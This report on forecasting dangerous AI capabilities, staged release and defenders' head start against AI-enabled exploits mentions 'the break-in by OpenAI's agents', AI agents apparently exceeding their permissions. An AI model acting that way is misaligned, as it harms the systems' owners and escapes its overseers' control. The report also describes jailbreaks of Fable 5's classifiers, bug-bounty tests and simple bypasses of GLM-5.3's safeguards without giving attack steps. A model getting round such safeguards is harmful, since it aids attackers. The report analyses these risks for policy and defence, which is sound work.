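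The gap between benchmark results and performance at real work probably differs between fields. An exploit either works or it doesn't, so a hacking model can practise and check its own results much as it does on a benchmark. Accounting, by contrast, involves unclear instructions, missing documents and clients who change their minds. Benchmark trends are therefore likely to be a better guide for a network operator than for an accounting firm, which might prepare too early if it relied on them.

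### How accurate have forecasts been?

Developers' short-range warnings have a fairly good record. In June 2025 OpenAI said it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" level in biology, meaning they could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A month later it launched ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, with the safeguards it requires for that level. In December 2025 it said it would plan as though each new model could reach "High" in cybersecurity, and in February 2026 it put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category.

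Both warnings came true within two months, but OpenAI itself decided whether they had. It applied the biology safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice in this way. A company can make such a forecast come true by classifying its next model cautiously. The warnings also left little time to prepare, and neither specified which model defenders should expect or when.

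Longer-range statements are harder to check. In October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman set a goal of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026. This was a target as much as a forecast, and "intern" can mean many things. Public models already complete day-long programming tasks, but METR's failed experiment with AI-designed evaluations suggests that they still lack some of the judgement that a research group would want. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027, a period that has only just begun. Models are closest to this standard in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

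Outside forecasters tend to give numbers, which makes their mistakes easier to see. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted a best time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance of it being between 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, compared with five for the model before it. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and raised it to over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Cotra may have overreacted to the Opus 4.6 result, which was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

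Other forecasters have also been wrong in both directions. Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that it had seemed plausible that models would reach eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but progress turned out to be slower. Early in 2026, *METR time horizons*, another LessWrong post, predicted that growth of about tenfold a year would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but growth was still tenfold in November.

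The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, made the largest recent revision. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his expected date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's forecasts only slightly and expressed somewhat more confidence in them. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

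In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even under the most aggressive version of their August model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening. They now think a company will probably be able to replace all its human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even Kokotajlo had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

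The new forecast relies heavily on one uncertain estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Outsiders also can't check most of the underlying evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) leaves out most of what METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. So the outside forecasters missed something that Anthropic could see much more easily, and learned of it only when Anthropic let an evaluator in.

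### Precursors and warning thresholds

A developer that can't predict when a dangerous ability will appear can still look for *precursor capabilities*, weaker abilities that usually come first. In the 32-step attack, a model that improves from 80% to 90% reliability per step would still fail nearly every time, but it would complete about nine steps on average instead of four. A tester who counted steps would notice the change long before the first complete attack. For biological weapons, a precursor might be finding errors in a laboratory procedure, which a model could do well before it could guide a beginner through the whole process.

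Matteo Pistillo and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research propose dividing the path to a dangerous capability into zones. When a developer's own tests revealed a precursor to that capability, the developer would report it to a government AI institute, which would protect the information more strictly as models approached the final zone. The Carnegie Endowment's if-then commitments similarly use a *tripwire*, a capability that should trigger strong and possibly expensive safeguards. To have those safeguards ready in time, a developer needs a lower threshold that gives early warning. Google said in 2025 that Gemini might reach a critical level in cybersecurity within months because the model had passed such a threshold.

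How far below the dangerous level a developer should set its warning depends on how fast models are improving. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can do 100-hour hacking tasks, and needs six months to prepare safeguards. If the length of hacking tasks that models can do doubles every eight months, as AISI first estimated, the warning should be set at about 60 hours. If it doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI later estimated, models go from 60 to 100 hours in about three and a half months, and the safeguards are about eleven weeks late. A warning at 40 hours would have left enough time, but it would have caused more false alarms if progress had slowed.

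Thresholds also give early warning only if precursor abilities appear in the expected order. A developer that watches for models that give better laboratory advice may miss one that makes the advice unnecessary, for example by operating automated equipment. Thresholds therefore work best for dangers that experts already understand.

### What tests can miss

A model that fails a test may still have the ability being tested, because a better prompt, more tools or a little extra training can bring it out. Ganguli and colleagues describe an early case in which a company adapted GPT-3 for a fantasy game called AI Dungeon. Players found that the right inputs could make the game discuss any topic, which gave them access to GPT-3's general abilities.

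Making more attempts can have a similar effect. Suppose a model succeeds at an attack in 5% of independent attempts. A developer who tests it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no successes. An attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success, and can easily tell which attempt worked. The developer could therefore correctly report that every test failed, even though the model can carry out the attack in practice.

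Testers can reduce this problem by giving the model good tools, a generous budget and many attempts, and by reporting all three. But they can't try every tool that people will build after release. Cotra pointed out in early 2026 that AI agents with a measured time horizon of only about 12 hours had written browsers and compilers, which would take people weeks or months. The instructions for those projects were unusually precise, so anyone reading a test result also needs to know how much help the model had.

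### A year ahead, a month ahead and after training

A year before release, a developer can responsibly give a range for a model's general ability and explain what would change it. If today's trend continues, public models in late 2027 will complete checkable software tasks that take a person two to seven weeks, though the figure could fall outside that range if the trend breaks again. A network operator could use this forecast to justify a larger repair budget. Predicting the model's particular skills would be little better than guesswork, except where precursors have already appeared.

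A new model usually exists a month before its release, and testing it then is far more informative than extending a trend. The time-horizon trend rises only from 27 hours to about 31 or 33 in a month, whereas Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in cybersecurity. No outside forecast would have shown that lead, but Anthropic's staff were using the model six weeks before the announcement. At this stage, a developer can name the abilities it has observed, give a likely release date and tell defenders which kinds of systems to repair first.

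Once training is complete, the developer can measure known abilities directly and report the results as minimums. But it can't list everything users will discover the model can do, and Anthropic's first impressions of Mythos Preview were too high in some respects and too low in others. A notice sent as soon as training ends will therefore probably need at least one correction before the model is released.

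## How does staged release work?

Staged release means making a model available in steps, by size, function or group of users, and watching what happens after each step before taking the next. This partly makes up for the limits of testing, because users will find abilities that testers missed. A developer can respond more easily if 50 known companies find a dangerous ability first than if millions of strangers do.

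### What a developer can hold back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes a range of options between keeping a model secret and publishing everything about it. A developer can run the model on its own computers and let people use it through a website or an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. The developer can also publish the model's *weights*, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer.

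Publishing the weights is the most important step because the developer can't undo it. A company that runs a model as a service can see how customers use it, limit their requests and close their accounts, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the safety filters in private. A developer can give the weights only to approved researchers, but Solaiman warns that the developer can't fully monitor whether those researchers share them.

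| What the developer stages | Example | Can it reverse the step? |
|---|---|---|
| Size: smaller versions first | GPT-2, 2019 | No, because OpenAI published the weights |
| Service first, weights later | Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Only until the weights are out |
| Users: selected organisations first | Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Yes, by closing accounts |
| Functions: filters on risky requests | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes, by changing the filters |
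| Results: patches, but no direct use of the model | Claude Security, August 2026 | Yes, by switching off the product |

In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users three days after launching them, because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using them and the company couldn't check nationality in real time. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who were using it to repair their software. Closing an account doesn't undo what its owner has already done with the model, such as writing a working exploit.

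### GPT-2 and Stable Diffusion

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible prose. It feared that people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation, so it first released only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. Between stages, OpenAI and outside partners looked for signs of misuse and studied what harm the larger versions might do.

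By November OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse. In a survey, people rated the full model's text as only slightly more credible than the next largest version's. OpenAI had also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

Critics had said from the start that OpenAI was overstating the danger, attracting publicity and keeping academics from studying the model. They were probably right about the danger of GPT-2 itself, but OpenAI didn't have the evidence for this when it made its decision in February, and it gathered some of it during the delay. Solaiman, who had worked on the release at OpenAI, notes that it was controversial but that some researchers still recommend staged release.

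Another weakness of staging by size is that a smaller version may not show what the full model can do. GPT-3's sudden jump in arithmetic made this clear a year later, since months of watching people use a smaller version would have revealed little about how well the full model could add. Staging by user avoids this problem because the first group tries the same model that others will get later.

Stability AI planned to release Stable Diffusion, its 2022 image generator, in two stages. It first ran the model as a service and intended to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Since the company was going to publish them anyway, it lost only preparation time. But 12 days is too short for serious research on a model's social effects, which Solaiman estimates takes at least several weeks and sometimes years. A similar leak of Mythos Preview would have ended the defenders' head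 start at once, so a developer that stages access also has to protect the weights from theft.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic first gave access to Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. They could use the model to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, and to test their defences by simulating attacks.

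Anthropic provided up to $100 million in usage credits, after which members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It asked partners to share what they learned with one another as far as they could, and promised a public report within 90 days. It planned to try its new safeguards first on a less capable Claude Opus model, where a mistake would do less damage.

Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Many worked in fields that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic chose organisations where an attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before it got the model.

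Even so, Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and Glasswing's roughly 200 members were at most about a thousandth of that number. The company said it couldn't yet offer such abilities to everyone because it didn't have strong enough safeguards, and nor did any other developer as far as it knew. One week later it released Fable 5 with safeguards it called robust enough for general use, which was sooner than a hospital that had read the first statement would reasonably have expected.

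### Fable 5 and its filters

The filters that set Fable 5 apart from Mythos 5 are separate AI systems called *classifiers*. They detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, as well as attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When a classifier detects any of these, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and Anthropic tells the user. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic on both models for 30 days to investigate misuse.

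A classifier can't reliably tell a defender from an attacker, since both may ask the model to find a flaw in the same program. Anthropic therefore set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. This margin also gives some protection against *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, because a small jailbreak may only unlock something harmless.

Researchers at Amazon soon tested this. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* points out that if jailbreaking were easy, the public would have a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the jailbreak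 had unlocked only what other models could already do. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks ordinary programming requests more often.

In August Anthropic added a stage between filtered public access and full access for a few. Business customers could use a product called Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan their code and list flaws with suggested patches. They couldn't give the model their own instructions, such as a request to write an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes plans to build the model into other companies' security products in the same way. This suits a hospital that wants its software repaired but has nobody who could use the model directly.

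### Three tiers for vetted users

On 6 October, Anthropic reorganised access for security workers into three tiers, each with fewer restrictions than the last. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
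| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Applicants for any tier must prove their identity and describe their work. For Red Team Access, a security firm also needs evidence of its record, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw. Its staff must pass background checks and work on devices that the firm controls. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify for Specialized Access, because most grid operators only need Defense Access. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into the Specialized Access tier.

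All three tiers prohibit extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage. An organisation is approved only for its own systems unless it gets separate permission to work for clients. Members generally have to let Anthropic keep their data, and the company can withdraw access if it sees a violation.

The tiers differ greatly. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated hacking tasks. For users without membership, the filters blocked every task at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they blocked 46. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. Protection under Red Team Access therefore depends almost entirely on checking who the users are and monitoring what they do. A stolen Red Team account would be far more useful to a criminal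 than a stolen Defense account.

OpenAI also restricts some abilities to vetted users through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. According to the security website AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April 2026, having earlier criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos. Anthropic kept its strongest model from the public and then gradually gave more people access, while OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale in April and reserved a specialised model for security workers. Both companies now rely on verifying identity, because the same request can be legitimate from one person and dangerous from another.

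### The November pause

Staged release protects people only if the developer is willing to stop between stages. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and pushed back some launches. It had found that its misuse classifiers weren't yet good enough for more capable models, and would wait until it had improved them. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

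Some news reports merged the release pause with a separate decision, announced in the same essay, to delay training the next model from November until at least January. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the training delay doesn't affect models already on sale. The difference matters to defenders because the training delay postpones a capability that doesn't exist yet, while the release pause keeps the public from using one that may already exist inside the company.

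Anthropic has promised to end the pause when the classifiers are good enough, not on a set date. That gives it less reason to release a model before it is safe, but defenders can plan around the promise only if they know what standard the classifiers must meet and how close the classifiers are to meeting it. Investors didn't seem to mind the delays, as Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when trading opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

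### Objections to staging

Staged release gives an advantage to whoever gets access first, and a private company chooses who that is. Glasswing's launch partners included two large security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, whose smaller competitors had to wait. Solaiman describes a general tension between limiting misuse and avoiding the concentration of power in a few wealthy organisations. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself, particularly when the company proposing the rules is ahead of its competitors.

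These partners maintain software that much of the world uses, so when they fix a flaw, outsiders benefit too. Individuals can also now apply for Defense Access, and the output price has fallen from $125 per million tokens for Mythos Preview to $40 for its latest successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. This is a good answer to the concern that outsiders will miss out on patches, but a weaker one to the concern that partners gain a commercial advantage. In April Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best home for such work, but in October it was still choosing the members itself, and the US government was involved only in the top tier.

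Withholding a model also makes it harder for outsiders to check what its developer says about it. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Anthropic disclosed neither the size of Mythos 5 nor its training data and methods. Outsiders have tested the safeguards, however. An external bug bounty, which rewards people for finding weaknesses, produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Such a jailbreak would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, and Britain's AISI did make progress towards one in a short trial. These tests are valuable, but the developer usually decides who runs them and for how long. Independent researchers without an invitation can study only the filtered version.

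Biology is the clearest example of what users lose while they wait for full access. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that this broad filter let everyone else start sooner, because the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months. In August an update cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%, but professional research and drug development remained blocked.

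That reply is convincing for programmers but much less so for biologists. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that its own protein experts had used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that it was investigating promising candidates for nine of 14 targets. Outside scientists couldn't yet do the same. Anthropic has since shortened the wait for approved life scientists by opening a verification programme similar to the one for security workers.

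## How long a head start do defenders need?

Protection is ready in time only if *H* ≥ *R*, where *H* is the defenders' head start and *R* is their response time.

For a software flaw, *R* includes finding the flaw, writing and testing a patch, and waiting for users to install it. By Anthropic's count, serious flaws found with Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch. *The Oracle's Gambit* cites a figure from the security firm Edgescan of about 63 days for the software sector's average time to remedy a flaw. If the 63 days begin when the patch comes out, *R* is about 77 days plus the time it takes to find the flaw.

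A 30-day window, the length in current US arrangements for notice before release, gives defenders much too little time to patch most systems. The patch would come out on day 14, leaving users 16 days to install it before attackers gained the capability. If installation took 63 days on average and proceeded at a steady pace, only about 13% of systems would have the patch by then, and the last would get it 126 days after it came out.

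Some defenders are much faster. Companies that tried an early version of Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Other protections, such as safer default settings, work without a patch and also make undiscovered flaws harder to exploit.

### Choosing a deadline

Security researchers faced a similar timing problem long before AI. Someone who finds a flaw usually tells the software's vendor privately, then has to decide how long to wait before making it public. In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) modeled this as a two-player game. A coordinator acting in the public interest sets the publication date, and the vendor, knowing that date, decides when to release a patch.

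An invented example shows why it is usually best to publish a flaw after a delay, rather than immediately or never. Suppose a vendor can finish a patch in 90 days with its normal staff, or in 30 days if it spends an extra $200,000. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who have found it themselves do $10,000 of damage a day. Once the flaw is public, it costs customers $500,000 a day until it is patched. The vendor bears a fifth of its customers' losses, through lost sales and refunds.

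| When the coordinator publishes | Vendor's patch | Damage to customers | Damage plus cost of hurrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | After 30 days | $15 million | $15.2 million |
| After 30 days | After 30 days | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Never | After 90 days | $900,000 | $900,000 |

Without a deadline, the vendor has no financial reason to hurry. Finishing 60 days sooner would spare customers $600,000, but the vendor's share of that is only $120,000, less than the cost of the extra work. A 30-day deadline gives the vendor a reason to hurry, because missing it would cost the vendor millions. Publishing at once also makes the vendor hurry, but leaves customers exposed while the vendor works on a fix.

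By convention, the software industry publishes a flaw 90 days after someone discovers it, sometimes with a 30-day extension. If a patch is ready sooner, the flaw is published about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. This is the kind of compromise Arora and colleagues describe, but their theory doesn't imply that 90 days is the best deadline. In the example, the best deadline is 30 days, and a 90-day deadline would work no better than keeping the flaw secret. For a flaw in a medical device, where a hurried patch could injure someone, the best deadline might be much longer.

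Deadlines of this kind work only under three conditions, and AI weakens all of them. Attackers must not already know about the flaw, the vendor must fix it before attackers find it, and users must have enough time to install the patch before attackers can work out what it repairs.

### What a patch gives away

A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so anyone who compares the old version with the new one can see roughly where the flaw was. People who haven't installed the patch are then at greater risk than before it came out. With open-source software, the risk can begin earlier, because developers often publish a change to the code before they send users the update. Security specialists call this delay the *patch gap*.

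In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested how much this gap matters for the Firefox browser. They used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) that the Chinese developer Z.ai released in August 2026. For six recent Firefox releases, the model turned published fixes into working exploits before users would have received the update, and each exploit cost roughly $1,000 in computing power. The experiment covered only Firefox, whose code is public, and products with secret code may be harder to attack this way.

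*Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Canann, 2019) models whether a vendor should release a fix for a flaw, given an attacker and users who install updates only if they think it is worth the trouble. Releasing the fix can be the best policy only if attackers can search for flaws easily. If searching is hard, attackers might never have found the flaw on their own, but they can learn about it from the fix while many users are still unprotected. If searching is easy, they would probably have found the flaw anyway. AI makes searching easier, which strengthens the case for releasing fixes, but it also shortens the time users have to install them.

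### A race between unequal steps

These older models treat the attacker's skill as fixed. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, an AI developer can change it by choosing a *window*, the number of weeks defenders have a new model before attackers get it. With a window of zero, everyone gets the model at the same time. The developer can also withhold the model from both sides.

One defender and one attacker then compete over up to three flaws for 48 weeks. Each can attempt one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit, and can then attack every week until all users have the patch. Once the patch is out, the attacker can also study it to build an exploit.

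Each step except shipping may fail and need another try. If it succeeds with probability *p* each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. For Mythos Preview, the paper puts the weekly chance of finding a flaw at 0.31 and of building an exploit at 0.26, so an attacker needs 3.2 + 3.8, or about seven weeks. A defender with the same model needs 3.2 weeks to find the flaw, 3.2 to write the patch, 2.7 to test it and one to ship it, or about ten. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview, gives these averages for a single flaw:

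| Who has which model | Attacker has an exploit | Defender ships a patch | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both have Mythos Preview | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Only the defender has Mythos Preview | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |

If both sides get the better model, the attacker's lead doubles. The defender also works faster, but Mythos Preview's biggest improvement is in building exploits, and no AI model makes users install patches sooner.

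With early access, the patch comes out before the exploit, but the defender's lead is small. Only about a sixth of systems have the patch by the time the average attacker with Opus 4.6 has an exploit. How long an exploit takes also depends on luck. On the paper's figures, an attacker who keeps working on the flaw has an 82% chance of having an exploit by the end of week ten with Mythos Preview, and still has a 54% chance with Opus 4.6. Early access therefore reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it.

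### Twelve weeks for one flaw, 24 for two

The best window balances the defender's losses against what the developer loses by waiting. The researchers calculated it 150 times for each of four successive releases, varying the success rates each time. For Mythos Preview, the release with the largest gain in attacking skill, early access was best in 95% of the runs, and the median window was 12 weeks. For Opus 4.6, a smaller improvement on its predecessor, the median was 11 weeks, but the middle 80% of results ranged from two to 15 weeks.

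Based on the averages, a 12-week head start seems reasonable for one flaw. The defender ships the patch after about ten weeks, and users finish installing it after about 19. An attacker who gets Mythos Preview in week 12 and starts from nothing needs another seven weeks, so they are ready just as the last users install the patch. The head start can be shorter than the full response time because attackers also need time to make use of the model.

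With two flaws, the best window is 24 weeks. The defender has twice as much work, and the first patch gives the attacker something to study while the second flaw is still open. Compared with immediate release, this window cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27 and the defender's loss by about 3.5 units, where one unit is the damage from a week's attack on completely unpatched systems.

Software makers face far more than two flaws. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed serious flaws that it hadn't yet reported to the software's maintainers. Large companies and large criminal groups can both work on many flaws at once, so the window doesn't simply grow with the number of flaws. But a volunteer who maintains a program alone is much like the model's defender, who can take only one step a week.

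Defenders can also shorten their response time. In the model, their losses depend most on how quickly they can write and test patches. However, installation takes longer than any other step. If users finished installing patches in about two weeks, attackers would no longer gain anything by studying the patches.

### How reliable are the figures?

The success rates come from five simulated experts, all of them the language model GPT-5.1 playing different roles, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each was given the same benchmark results. If GPT-5.1's estimates of how benchmarks relate to real attacks are wrong, all five experts will probably be wrong in the same direction. The 150 draws reflect only how much the five experts' estimates differed, so the 95% is not the probability that early access was the right policy.

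Some of the model's rates look too slow. By the paper's estimate, an attacker with Mythos Preview needs over three weeks on average to turn a patch into an exploit, but according to its introduction this now takes hours. The researchers found that this rate affected their results less than any other. Defenders' rates look slow too, since writing and testing a patch takes almost six weeks in the model but took two weeks in Anthropic's count. If both sides are faster than the model assumes, installation makes up an even larger share of the response time.

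The model also uses an optimistic installation time. It takes Edgescan's 63 days as the time until every user has the patch, but that figure is an average. If full installation takes twice as long, defenders need a longer window than the model estimates.

The developer's loss from delay is an assumption, since no public data exist. The paper sets it at 0.05 units a week, within a range where the choice of window is not trivial. At that rate, a 24-week delay loses the developer 1.2 units and reduces the defender's losses by 3.5. At three times that rate, the developer would lose 3.6 units, and a shorter window would be better. The calculation also assumes that the developer cares as much about the defender's losses as about its own. The paper acknowledges that a developer that cares less would choose a shorter window than society would want.

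Other simplifications partly offset each other. The defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which no real defender can do. The attacker attacks whenever it can, regardless of cost or the risk of arrest.

For actual releases, the model's most important omission is other developers. Attackers in the model stay one generation behind for as long as the developer chooses, because the developer has no rivals and nobody leaks or steals its AI system. The 24-week figure means much less if attackers can get a similar system elsewhere after 16 weeks.

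### The limit set by other developers

If *W* is the developer's window and *L* is the time until attackers can get the capability elsewhere, the head start is whichever is shorter:

*H* = min(*W*, *L*)

*L* corresponds to the period Toner calls an adaptation buffer. A developer can choose any *W*, but waiting longer than *L* gives defenders no extra time. Bernardi and colleagues point out that controlling how AI spreads becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

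Toner distinguishes between following the most advanced AI and keeping a particular ability from criminals, two aims that people often confuse. A government can do the first by watching the few companies able to pay for the largest training runs. The second is much harder, because an ability such as helping a novice attack a power grid gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone who owned enough soil to extract the uranium from.

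*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how the price of a given AI ability falls. As training methods improve, developers need less computation for the same result. More developers can then afford the ability, which the paper calls the *access effect*. Every developer also gets more from its existing budget, which it calls the *performance effect*, so the biggest spender reaches a new ability first. By the time a second developer reaches it, the first has usually moved on to something better.

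A simple formula describes the access effect. If an ability costs *C* to train today and the cost halves every *h* months, a developer with budget *B* can afford it after *h* × log₂(*C*/*B*) months. For example, if the cost is $100 million and halves every nine months, a company with $25 million has to wait 18 months, and a group with $3 million has to wait almost four years. The formula leaves out imitation. A developer can catch up sooner by training its model on a leading model's answers or by hiring the people who built that model.

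The performance effect helps defenders because they can use the newest model against attackers who have an older one. Toner thinks this works to some extent, but only as part of a broader effort. A better model can find a hospital's security weaknesses, but someone still has to repair them, which means interrupting the hospital's work.

### How far behind are the others?

GPT-5.5 came out only 16 days after Mythos Preview, though with restrictions on its use for hacking. Open-weight models are further behind, but they matter more for *L* because users can remove their safeguards.

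In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that leading open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best models released four months earlier. On the networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack unaided, it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it used few networks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also found GLM-5.2's hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, from February.

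Other estimates are similar. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts Chinese models seven months behind American ones. Across all abilities, Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. That lag had grown slightly since October 2025, while the lag AISI found in hacking shrank, so a figure for one field may not hold in another.

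The lag until anyone can run such a model at home is longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year. Well-funded criminals don't have to wait for that, because they can rent larger computers. They also pay less than they would for closed models. AISI estimated that a long attack attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed models it was compared with.

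The average lag of open-weight models is a poor guide to how long they will take to match a capability jump. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in hacking ability. If open-weight models had followed that trend four to seven months behind, they would have taken 11 to 14 months to match it. AISI warned in July that its results couldn't show whether open models would repeat the jump.

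The first serious candidate, GLM-5.3, came out the next month. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits on its own. In simulated tests, simple techniques got around its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic had expected other companies to need at least six months to match Mythos Preview, and GLM-5.3 came out after four to five months.

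It is less clear whether GLM-5.3 is as capable as Mythos Preview. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in calling GLM-5.3 dangerous. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. Since it was released in August, that would put it level with the best closed models of January or February, which predate Mythos Preview. But the Firefox experiment shows that GLM-5.3 doesn't have to match Mythos Preview to end defenders' head start on many flaws.

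Open-weight models help defenders too, particularly those no developer has chosen for early access. The AI platform Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The article also includes the counterargument that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

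The dates of these releases can be set against the 77 days that defenders need on average to write and install a patch.

| Possible end of the head start | Days after 7 April 2026 | Compared with 77 days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with restrictions | 16 | 61 too few |
| A 30-day window | 30 | 47 too few |
| Fable 5, with filters | 63 | 14 too few |
| *The Oracle's Gambit*, one flaw | 84 | 7 to spare |
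| GLM-5.3, with weak safeguards | 116 to 146 | 39 to 69 to spare |
| *The Oracle's Gambit*, two flaws | 168 | 91 to spare |

If the safeguards on GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 stopped most attackers, the head start lasted until August. That was long enough to repair a flaw found in April, provided the repair took no longer than average. It was shorter than the 24 weeks recommended for two flaws, and Anthropic couldn't have reached 24 weeks by withholding its own model longer.

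The head start was also shorter for organisations that joined late. The 150 or so that Anthropic added on 2 June had only 60 to 90 days before GLM-5.3 came out. A water company that found a serious flaw in its first week with the model could have run out of time before every system had the patch.

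## Did early access to Claude Mythos help defenders?

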